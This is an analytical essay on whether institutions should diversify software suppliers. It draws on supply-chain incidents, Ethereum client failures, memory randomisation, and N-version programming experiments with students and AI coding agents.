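A more recent case involves LiteLLM, a free software library that lets a program use AI models from many providers through one interface. In 2026 attackers distributed a manipulated version of it. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that they did so through a compromised security scanner, a tool meant to find dangerous code, and that the attack hit more than 2,500 organisations. Netzwoche's *Hacker erbeuten mit gefälschter KI-Bibliothek Anmeldedaten bekannter Grosskonzerne* (2026)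 puts the number at almost 2,500, some of them very well known, and reports that the leaked archive contains login credentials.

These organisations lost data, but attackers may not have gone on to break into all of them. Stolen credentials are useful only until their owner changes them, so changing them quickly can limit the damage.

The LiteLLM compromise complicates the case for supplier diversity. Developers use the library partly to switch between model providers and avoid depending on one. A company with contracts with three providers could still have lost its access keys for all three through LiteLLM.

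### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its security agent, and crashed Windows machines around the world. Although no attack was involved, the outage showed how far and how fast one supplier's update can spread.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) traces the crashes to a defective update, a data file that listed suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking software let the file through. When Falcon read it, Falcon tried to use memory outside the permitted range and Windows crashed. Macs and Linux machines did not crash. The update was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and only computers that were online in those 78 minutes received it.

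Cautious customers could choose to run Falcon one or two versions behind, but that setting did not apply to this kind of file. CrowdStrike also sent such files to everyone at once, though it has since promised to send them to a small group first. If it had sent this file to 1% of machines and waited, the file would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. A staggered release gives customers some of the benefit of diversity because they run different versions for a few hours. This works well against a crash, which everyone notices, but it would have done little against the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months.

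Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. The effects were so wide because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet services from outside for a ransomware project when the outage happened. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), they report that they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for monitoring unborn babies and viewing scans.

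Tully and colleagues could not see inside the hospitals, so they don't know which ones had workarounds or whether any patients were harmed. They also looked only at organisations that use the same brand of records software. Still, coincidence can't explain the result, because one of their two methods picked up 128 failures on 19 July, compared with about six on a normal day.

Most of the hospital services came back within six hours, but about 8% stayed down for more than two days because technicians had to repair each computer by hand. By 29 July about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

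The CrowdStrike file that crashed 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes contained settings, not program code. Such a file can crash a machine, but it is not obvious that it can control one, so the incident does not show that an attacker in CrowdStrike's position could have taken over that many computers in that time. New versions of the program do contain code, but CrowdStrike was already releasing those in stages. However, the 8.5 million figure leaves out computers that were switched off at the time, and an attacker could have kept going for longer than 78 minutes.

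### From exposure to harm

The table compares exposure with harm in the four incidents that have figures for both.

| Incident | Exposed | Harmed | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | up to 18,000 customers | fewer than 100 customers | about nine months |
| Microsoft key | essentially every Exchange Online account | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | about a month |
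| NotPetya | about 80% of Ukrainian businesses | more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine, and others abroad | over ten weeks for the backdoor, almost none for the destruction |
| CrowdStrike | Windows machines that ran Falcon and were online | about 8.5 million machines | almost none |

Few of the exposed customers in the first two rows came to harm, but good defences explain only a little of that. The attackers were spies who wanted particular people's mail and preferred not to be caught. The NotPetya attackers had the same kind of access, kept it quiet for weeks, and then chose to wreck their victims' systems. For an institution worried about a hostile attacker with large ambitions, the number of customers exposed is a better guide to the possible damage than the number harmed.

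NotPetya also shows that attackers tend to lose their access through a supplier once they use it openly. Cisco Talos pointed out that the attackers gave up a way into most Ukrainian businesses, and thought it unlikely they would have done so unless they had, or could easily get, another way into the targets they cared about most.

All these incidents are well documented because they were large or embarrassing, so we can't infer from them how much damage a typical supplier compromise does. Many supplier compromises are small. In one from November 2026, hackers used leaked credentials from Qubole, a data-processing company, to steal files and passwords from just over a dozen organisations (Arghire, 2026, *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack*).

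*Attacks on Tech Firms Behind Most Third-Party Data Breach Victims* (Coker, 2026) reports a finding by the consultancy Kroll that a breach at another company had affected 69% of the past year's data breach victims. This is a share of victims, not of breaches, so it could mean that attacks on suppliers are common, or that they are rare and large. For example, if 97 of 100 breaches hit one organisation each and the other three hit suppliers with 72 customers each, those three would account for 69% of the victims.

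Undiscovered compromises are missing too, and there may be quite a few. The State Department caught the mailbox spies with an alert it had built itself and a log that almost no other victim had. If it had bought the cheaper licence, which did not include that log, the operation might have gone on much longer.

None of these attackers was trying to seize control of a state. NotPetya came closest, as a foreign military's attack on a country's economy, but it wiped computers, and someone who wanted to take power through a captured supplier would need the machines to keep working. Officials would also have to keep trusting what appeared on their screens after the first signs of trouble. The incidents are good evidence that one supplier can expose thousands of institutions and that destruction can spread faster than any response, but they provide almost no evidence on whether an attacker could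 turn such a compromise into lasting control.

### Systems that run several programs on purpose

A few important systems already use different programs for the same job so that no single flaw can stop them. An old example is the internet's root name servers, where a computer starts when it has to find a website's address from scratch. Twelve organisations run these servers, using several different programs. Dutch developers wrote one of the programs, NSD, partly so that the root would not depend entirely on an older one called BIND.

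The DNS root has survived some serious attacks, but they provide little evidence about software diversity. In October 2002, attackers flooded all 13 of the root's server addresses with traffic for about an hour. Some became unreachable from much of the internet, but hardly any users noticed, largely because the root had spare capacity and computers store the answers to earlier lookups. A flood tests how much traffic a server can handle, whichever program it runs.

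Ethereum provides a better test. It is a public blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers around the world keep in agreement. Independent teams have written several versions of its software, called clients, from a common specification. In 2016 an attacker deliberately targeted Geth, the most popular client, with transactions that forced it to perform a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times for each block of the ledger. Diversity worked as intended. Other clients did not share the weakness, and they helped keep the network running while Geth's developers fixed it.

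Since 2022 Ethereum has relied on validators, who put up money as a deposit and vote on each new block. A block becomes final, meaning practically irreversible, when validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it. This makes it possible to say exactly how much a client's share matters:

- If a client with less than one-third of the deposits fails, the others can still make blocks final.
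- If a client with more than one-third fails, new blocks may still appear, but none of them becomes final until enough validators return.
- If a client with more than two-thirds has a bug that makes it accept an invalid block, the network can make the error final.

In December 2025, shortly after an upgrade, a bug overloaded Prysm, a client that ran roughly a fifth of the validators. Participation in the voting fell to about 75%, and the network missed 248 of 1,344 possible blocks over four and a half hours. It kept finalizing blocks throughout, but participation was only about eight percentage points above the level required to do so. The same bug in a client with twice Prysm's share would have stopped finalization.

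In May 2023, a shared problem overloaded two Ethereum clients, Prysm and Teku, and more than half the validators dropped out. New blocks continued to appear, but none became final for about 25 minutes one day and about an hour the next. Having two clients did not help the validators that ran them, because both failed from the same cause.

Client diversity on Ethereum protects the accuracy and survival of a public record and does not have to protect secrets. Every client processes the same public data, so when one fails the others already have everything they need. Most institutions lack this advantage. A ministry that gives half its staff a second email service does not get a spare copy of the first half's mail, and keeping a full copy with both suppliers would give a spy two places to steal it from.

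SolarWinds adopted a version of the same idea after its own breach. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and compares the results. An attacker repeating the 2020 attack would have to tamper with all three in the same way. This gives customers some protection without buying a second product, but the comparison would not catch malicious code in the source that all three environments use.

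In January 2024, roughly 80% of Ethereum's validators ran the same client, Geth, even though several good alternatives were available for free. That month a bug stopped the validators running another client, Nethermind, which were about 8% of the total, and the rest of the network carried on. A bug that made Geth accept an invalid block could have brought down the whole network.

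## Which attacks uniform systems make worse and which they prevent

The US Air Force adopted uniformity as a defence. In 2006 it began requiring one standard set-up on every Windows workstation on its unclassified and classified networks, as Lopez (2006) describes in *Standard Desktop Configuration keeps AFMC ahead of "bad guys"*. Some security experts worried that one attack would then work on every desktop. On 30 October 2007, at the Air Force's request, 18 speakers from industry and universities met to examine the risk. Fred Schneider and his Cornell colleague Ken Birman wrote up the results, which are the most developed reply to the monoculture argument. (Fred Schneider is a different person from Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report on Microsoft.)

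Schneider and Birman sorted attacks by the kind of weakness they exploit and by who introduced it. The examples of configuration and trust attacks below come from Birman's (2014) lecture for the Cornell course *CS5412*.

- **Configuration attacks** exploit a bad set-up, which is the fault of whoever installed the software. An administrator might install a mail program with its back door switched on.
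- **Technology attacks** exploit a mistake by the people who wrote the software. The Slammer worm used one in Microsoft's database program.
- **Trust attacks** exploit one machine's or person's trust in another, which the network's designer allowed. A hospital worker with legitimate access to patient records might look up a celebrity's.

### One expert set-up

Uniformity helps most against configuration attacks. Suppose 500 people each set up one office computer, and each has a 1% chance of leaving a dangerous opening. On average five computers will be open, and the chance that at least one is open is over 99%. If experts instead design a single set-up for all 500, with a 0.1% chance of making such a mistake, there is a 99.9% chance that no computer is open and a 0.1% chance that all of them are.

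This matters a lot if attackers often get in through misconfigured software. Schneider and Birman believed they did, but had no data and suggested that the National Security Agency could check. The agency's analysts had already told John Gilligan, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, that misconfigured software accounted for about 80% of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks they had to clean up, according to Nextgov's *Misconfigured software poses significant security challenges* (2011). That figure relies on Gilligan's memory of a briefing and covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Subtle technology attacks are probably more common among unnoticed attacks.

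Before the Air Force adopted a standard configuration, technicians had to patch each machine by hand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Every Second Counts*. Under a contract Gilligan negotiated, Microsoft tested every new patch on that configuration before releasing it. Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010) reports that patching then took days instead of weeks and that help desk calls halved. GAO's *Information Security* reviews the standard configurations that the federal government later set for its own desktops and laptops.

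Faster patching also helps against technology attacks. A known flaw that stays open for three days instead of 57 gives attackers about one-nineteenth as long to exploit it. The 2003 critics of Microsoft gave little weight to this security benefit of uniformity. Faster patching doesn't protect against flaws that the software's maker hasn't found yet.

A standard set-up doesn't stay standard by itself. Schneider and Birman point out that users change their machine's configuration whenever they visit a website that installs something. Blocking all such downloads would keep the machines uniform but could make them much less useful.

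### Shared code and shared trust

Uniformity makes technology attacks worse because, as the 2003 report argued, an exploit that works on one machine works on all of them. Schneider and Birman accepted this, and they also expected the Air Force's success against configuration attacks to push attackers towards technology attacks, because a foreign state has no reason to use a subtle attack until the obvious ones stop working.

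They also warned about less visible shared code. An organisation can save money by running many servers on one physical machine, with a program called a virtual machine manager to keep them apart. An attacker who takes over that program controls every server on the machine, even if the servers run different operating systems.

Diversity can backfire when an attack exploits trust between computers. Organisations often group their computers into enclaves, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. An intruder who captures one member can use that trust to capture the rest. The intruder needs only one flaw to get in, and has more to choose from if the members run different software.

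Suppose an enclave runs four platforms, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, and an attacker who compromises any machine can get into all the others. The chance of losing the whole enclave that year is nearly 4%, compared with 1% if it ran a single platform. Using four suppliers adds risk here because the enclave lacks the containment that separate networks would provide.

NotPetya worked partly this way when it logged in to patched machines with stolen passwords. Schneider and Birman proposed least privilege as the remedy, which means giving each machine and user only the access they need. They admitted that no ready-made product could provide this and that it would mean redesigning the enclaves.

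Schneider and Birman analyze machines that trust each other, but customers also trust their supplier. By Schneider and Birman's definition, the tainted SolarWinds update was a trust attack too, since it relied on customers' willingness to install whatever SolarWinds sent. Diversity has the opposite effect here, because a second supplier limits how many institutions the first can expose. The workshop was about desktops, and the two did not consider a compromised supplier.

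### Artificial diversity

Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture and add artificial diversity, which is automatic random variation between copies of the same program. Their 2009 paper, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination "a very sensible defense". The Air Force would still have only one set-up to maintain, while attackers would face machines that differed in the details their exploits depend on.

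The main form of artificial diversity is memory-layout randomisation. It works against attacks such as the buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has set aside room for:

1. The attacker studies a copy of the program and notes where in memory a useful routine sits, such as one that runs any command it receives.
2. The attacker sends the target an overlong message. The excess spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites the return address, which tells the program where to continue.
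3. The program jumps to the attacker's chosen routine and runs the attacker's command.

If every copy of the program uses the same layout, this message works on every machine. With randomisation, the operating system shifts large blocks of memory by a random distance, usually each time the program starts, and adjusts the program's internal references so that it still works. The attacker's message still overwrites the return address, but the routine is no longer at the address the message supplies. *Oreo* (2024) explains that the program occupies only a small part of the region it can be moved within, so a wrong guess will usually hit an invalid address and crash the program. According to Angelos Keromytis, a speaker at the workshop, an attack typically stops within two to four instructions.

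Randomisation turns a compromise into an outage. Schneider and Birman worried about this because an air force needs its command systems to keep running in combat. For most institutions, though, an outage is better than a compromise, because staff notice a crash and a crashed program doesn't leak files or falsify accounts.

The protection is only probabilistic, because an attacker may guess the layout. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked a Linux version with 16 random bits, or 65,536 possible positions. Their target was the Apache web server, which replaces a crashed process with a new one with the same layout, so they could keep guessing and rule out one position each time. On average they needed about 32,768 guesses, and they took over the server in 216 seconds. Choosing a new layout after every crash would only have doubled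 the average number of guesses.

Adding random bits helps much more, since each one doubles the work. Shacham and colleagues therefore thought moving from 32-bit to 64-bit computers, which have far more addresses, was the most promising remedy. Linux on 64-bit computers later used 28 random bits to place its shared libraries. At the speed of the 2004 attack, guessing them would take about ten days.

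### What later practice has shown

Operating-system makers widely adopted the idea. OpenBSD turned on randomisation by default in 2003, Linux followed in 2005, Microsoft shipped it to customers in Windows Vista by early 2007, and Apple added it to the iPhone in 2011. Dan Geer felt vindicated when Microsoft announced its version, according to eWeek.

Systems differ in how well they randomise memory, though. Binosi, Carminati and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, measured how unpredictable memory layouts are and found that Windows and macOS often failed to randomise programs and libraries adequately. Linux did better, but its randomisation weakened in 2022, when version 5.18 began placing large files at coarser intervals. This left only 19 random bits in the address of a library that nearly every program uses. At the 2004 guessing speed, the time needed to guess that address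 fell from ten days to about half an hour.

An attacker may not have to guess addresses. The system shifts each block as a whole, so one leaked address reveals where everything else in the block is. Some attacks get these addresses from the processor itself, and *Oreo* proposes a defence against them.

New kinds of system can also bring back uniformity that earlier systems had removed. In *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, Wollman and Hastings (2026) studied OSv, a unikernel, which is a stripped-down operating system that runs a single application. They found that copies of OSv had nearly identical memory layouts, more than 20 years after OpenBSD had dealt with the problem. They fixed this by changing a few core routines.

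It is hard to say how many attacks randomisation has prevented. Major worms became rare after 2005, but Windows did not randomise its memory until Vista, so something else must have started the decline. WannaCry and NotPetya still spread through Windows machines ten years after Vista's release. Randomisation has probably made exploits harder to write, but a shared flaw is still dangerous.

*N-Variant Systems* describes a defence that does not rely on chance, in which a computer runs two or more variants of a program side by side on the same input. If no memory address is valid in every variant, an attack that depends on a particular address must fail in at least one of them, and the system can detect the difference. The attacker gains nothing by learning the memory layouts, because the defence does not depend on keeping them secret. The drawback is that the computer has to do the same work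 at least twice.

None of these techniques protects against a malicious supplier. They change how a program is laid out in memory but not what it does, and a backdoor is part of what the program does. Even if SolarWinds' customers had randomised Orion perfectly, the backdoor would still have worked. Randomisation would not have stopped the spies who forged logins with Microsoft's key either, because the mail servers were running their normal code.

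### Ranum, Aucsmith and Schneier

Marcus Ranum thought the debate was a distraction. He argued this in an essay on "monoculture hype", and in a 2005 message to a firewall mailing list he called the concept of a software monoculture "ridiculous". His best argument, reported in CRN's *Security Guru*, is that planting three strains of corn protects a farmer against some diseases, but deer will eat all three if there is no fence.

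Ranum is right that many attacks work regardless of which software the victim runs. A convincing phishing email works as well on a Mac user as on a Windows user, and a flood of traffic can knock any web server offline. An institution without basic defences should start with those. *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (2003), by the technology analyst firm RedMonk, adds that even the Blaster worm did relatively little damage at organisations that had patched their machines or put firewalls on them. But defences are also software, and sharing them can make institutions fail together. In 2024, CrowdStrike's customers' computers crashed at the same time because they all ran the same security software.

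A related objection, made in Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons*, is that mistakes such as buffer overflows turn up in all software, so diversity would slow attackers without keeping them out. This is true of a determined attacker with one target, but the extra work on each product may make it impractical to compromise 500 institutions at once.

Dave Aucsmith's 2003 reply to Geer, in *Monoculture*, makes a better case for uniformity. He defends a standard core with varied defences by comparing it to living things, which vary in their defences but share basic chemistry such as the Krebs cycle, by which cells get energy from food. Evolution kept the cycle because it is efficient. An organisation that runs several platforms may also have to write its applications several times, which adds complexity. But the biological comparison also counts against him, because fluoroacetate,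 a poison that blocks the Krebs cycle, kills a very wide range of animals.

Schneier revised his own position on monoculture in a 2010 essay. He still called it dangerous, but he thought a single operating system that experts had locked down was far more secure than two managed by people with less expertise. He also argued that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so adding a second product makes it less secure. Since he also thought that two products bring little more variety than one, he saw little reason to buy the second.

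Whether two products are better than one depends on what the attacker has to capture. Suppose each product has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year:

- If capturing either product is enough, the attacker's chance rises from 1% to about 2%. Stealing a document that two departments both hold is a case of this.
- If the attacker needs both, the chance falls from 1% to 0.01%. Falsifying a ministry's accounts and also the auditor's evidence is a case of this.

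The same pair of products can therefore be twice as bad as one or a hundred times better. Schneier's weakest-component rule fits a single company's network, where an attacker often needs only one way in, but it fits much less well where institutions check one another. Loic Nageleisen, a reader who commented when Schneier reposted the essay as *Software Monoculture*, made a similar point about scale. He compared a company to one farmer, who may find several varieties of potato too much trouble, and argued that the famine analogy applies to the country as a whole. If half of Ireland's companies used different systems, half would keep running.

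The hundredfold improvement assumes that the two products really are independent, which is a lot to assume.

Uniformity can help defenders find attacks. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose that many copies of one program share the work of monitoring for attacks and alert each other when one detects something. The more copies there are, the less each has to check. This would work well against a worm that starts with a few victims, but not against a tainted update that reaches every copy at once, because there would be no unaffected copies left to alert.

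### Which attack does the institution most fear?

Schneider and Birman's classes give an institution a practical test: which class of attack does it most fear?

A town council whose likely attackers are criminals looking for careless set-ups should standardise on one expert configuration and patch it quickly. If its main worry is flaws in the software itself, it should also make sure its programs use randomisation. A second product might help too, if its machines don't share an enclave with the first. A hospital that fears an intruder moving from one computer to the next should reduce the trust between its computers, since a second platform could make the problem worse.

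Perfect configuration and randomized memory layouts do little to protect a court or central bank from a captured supplier, because the supplier's next update will still install. The institution needs either a supplier that the attacker hasn't captured or a way to do its essential work without one.

Capable attackers use the easiest method that works, so the record of past attacks mostly reflects the weaknesses that were easiest to exploit. To answer the question, the institution needs to ask what attackers would try after it had fixed those weaknesses, as well as counting past attacks.

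## Why two suppliers may still fail together

When an attacker needs to capture both suppliers, the benefit of adding a second depends on the two being independent, which different brand names do not guarantee.

An attacker can compromise two suppliers by exploiting a flaw they share, or by breaking into each separately, even if they have nothing in common. An institution can reduce the danger from shared flaws by finding out what its suppliers have in common. This does little against separate break-ins, which depend on the attacker's time, money and skill.

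Much of the best evidence on shared flaws comes from engineers who were worried about accidents, not attackers.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so a mistake in one version does no harm if the others are right. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but it mostly stayed within safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

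Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million tests and checked their answers against a trusted reference program.

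Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million. At these rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Similar teaching can't explain this, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. About half the faults turned up in more than one program. For instance, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle at one of the points. If the points are on a line, that angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

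Programs that share a mistake don't always fail together, though. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The study does have limits, since its programmers were students and its longest program was only about 1,000 lines. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that later experiments also found that separately written programs tend to fail together.

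When Knight and Leveson grouped their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were still considerably worse than some single programs, so a buyer could not count on that improvement.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why separate teams fail together even if they never communicate. Their model, which Littlewood and colleagues set out in detail, starts from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Averaging over all the inputs the program will meet,

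chance that one program fails = E[θ]

chance that two programs both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty θ varies between inputs. The term (E[θ])² is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Because the variance is never negative, they fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

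Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails 0.5% of the time. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together 0.0025% of the time, but they actually do so 1% × ½ × ½, or 0.25%, of the time, which is a hundred times higher. The first program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the second more likely to fail too.

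Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, asked what happens if the teams must use different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B,

chance that both fail = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, they never fail together if the hard 1% of inputs for method A does not overlap with the hard 1% for method B.

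Whether two suppliers solve the problem differently matters more than whether they have separate offices. Aircraft designers apply this when they measure altitude with instruments that rely on different physical principles. A finance ministry might do the equivalent by confirming large payments by telephone, which could be a better check than a second accounting program.

### Attackers choose the inputs

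These formulas average over the inputs that arise in normal use, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send. In the example, an attacker who knows which inputs are hard and sends only those will make two newly written programs fail together 25% of the time instead of 0.25%. An input that defeats both programs once will usually defeat them every time. Security therefore depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find, not on how often it turns up by chance.

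However, most failures are not compromises. A program that miscalculates an angle gives the wrong answer, but doesn't usually let an intruder take control of the computer. The experiments are good evidence that separate teams make the same mistakes, but they don't measure how often one exploit would compromise two suppliers' products.

### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language. Forty-eight produced a program that passed 200 tests, and those programs went on to the million-test trial.

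Twenty-seven programs never failed, but on 429 tests two or more programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Using different languages often made no difference. In 146 pairs, the two programs used different languages and both failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle containing three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like an ordinary mistake, like those the students made.

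Majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so the groups' average of 131 is only about a quarter lower. Voting corrects a mistake only if no more than one of the three programs makes it. If the programs had been independent, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times, because the 115 expected coincidences, spread over 1,128 pairs, come to about 0.1 per pair, and a group of three contains three pairs.

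*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found much the same across 224 programming problems and 12 AI models. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct solution from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Rewording the instructions to a model made almost no difference.

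The overlap was worse for extreme inputs, such as the largest number a program must accept. On these inputs, nearly 72% of pairs failed together more often than chance predicts. This is bad for security because attackers often use extreme inputs. A buffer overflow, for example, starts with a message that is too long.

Many of the 12 models were small or old, so newer ones may give different figures. The overlap also depended heavily on which models were paired, and was about three times as large for the pair with the most in common as for the pair with the least. A buyer who wants two programs to check each other should therefore measure how much their failures overlap before choosing them.

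### What a small shared risk does

Suppose three institutions each use a different supplier, and each supplier has a 10% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that all three institutions are compromised in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

Now suppose that 2 percentage points of each supplier's 10% come from a common shock, meaning a single event that compromises all three, such as an attack on a library they all use. Let q be the chance that a supplier falls for its own reasons in a year without the shock. The total is still 10%, so

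0.02 + 0.98q = 0.10, which gives q ≈ 8.16%

all three fall: 0.02 + 0.98q³ ≈ 2.05%

at least one falls: 1 − 0.98(1 − q)³ ≈ 24.1%

| Arrangement | All three institutions compromised | At least one compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent suppliers | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three suppliers with a 2% common shock | about 2.05% | about 24.1% |
| One shared supplier | 10% | 10% |

The average number of institutions lost is 0.3 a year in all three rows. With three suppliers, a common shock makes losing all three institutions in the same year about 20 times as likely, even though it accounts for only a fifth of each supplier's risk. Even so, that outcome is about five times as likely with one shared supplier as with three suppliers and a common shock.

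Adding more suppliers barely helps after that. With five suppliers and the same shock, the chance of losing all of them is still just over 2%. Making each supplier safer doesn't help much either. If q fell by half, the chance of losing all three would drop only from 2.05% to 2.01%. Halving the common shock to 1%, while keeping each supplier's total at 10%, would cut that chance to about 1.07%. An institution worried about joint compromise should therefore focus on finding what its suppliers share.

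Past experience won't reveal whether there is a common shock. Ten years without a joint compromise would be 99% likely if the suppliers were independent and still 81% likely with the 2% shock. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly argues that when failures of life-critical software are extremely rare, no practical experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently.

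### Different brands with the same parts

Operating systems from different makers seem to share fairly few flaws. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance: Myth or Reality?* (2011), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues searched about 15 years of US government records for flaws that affected more than one of 11 operating systems. Excluding flaws in applications, more than half of the 55 possible pairs shared at most one flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Closely related systems, such as two versions of Windows, shared many more.

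This is some of the best evidence that changing brands can help, but it covers only reported flaws in one layer of software. Two institutions with different operating systems may still depend on the same parts elsewhere.

Products from different suppliers may rely on the same library. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, which the rival web servers Apache and nginx both use for encryption. A company that ran both could have leaked secrets from both. Attackers also target libraries. One attacker spent more than two years gaining the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, and in 2024 hid a backdoor in it. Debian and Fedora, two separate versions of Linux, had already included the code in test releases when a Microsoft engineer found the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long.

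Two software companies may rent computers from the same cloud provider. When part of Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025, the messaging apps Signal and Snapchat both had outages. Nobody had attacked Amazon, but an intruder who controlled the cloud's administration could have interfered with both companies' servers.

**Chips.** The Spectre flaw, disclosed in 2018, affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. It could let one program read another's secrets, whether the computer ran Windows, Linux or macOS. To guard against shared processor flaws, Airbus and Boeing both put different processors in their redundant flight computers, as Littlewood and colleagues report. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch mistakes in the requirements.

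An institution can ask each supplier for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Comparing two lists will show which libraries the products share, but usually not whether the suppliers rent from the same cloud or employ the same contractor.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that independence must be judged for each pair of organisations, since a checker may be independent of one software maker but share another's blind spots. Standards for checking software usually require the checker to have separate technical staff, management and money. Ghanem notes that two organisations can meet these requirements and still miss the same flaws because they use the same AI model. He proposes testing whether the checker misses the maker's own flaws more often than flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 30% of the maker's flaws but only 10% of the others, a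 flaw is three times as likely to get past both as it would be if they were independent.

### When everyone shares the mathematics

Encryption is the hardest shared layer to avoid, because two organisations can exchange encrypted messages only if they use the same method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on, while testing AI models it had not yet released. No single company's software is to blame, because the problem is in the mathematics that the methods use.

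The two companies have not named the affected methods or explained how to attack them, and they consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. The US government's post-quantum standards are not affected. These are newer methods that use different mathematics and are intended to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

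Three days earlier, on 5 December, the US government had acknowledged in a joint statement published by the National Security Agency (NSA) that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use, but it found no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several older methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that some of these are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. The guidance does not identify those methods as broken. On 3 December, experts had told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should switch quickly anyway.

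A practical break in a common signature method would be especially serious for supplier diversity. Software companies digitally sign each update, and customers' computers reject updates without a valid signature. An attacker who could forge these signatures could make malicious updates appear to come from any supplier that used that method, but would still have to deliver them to customers' machines. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the new weaknesses affect signatures at all.

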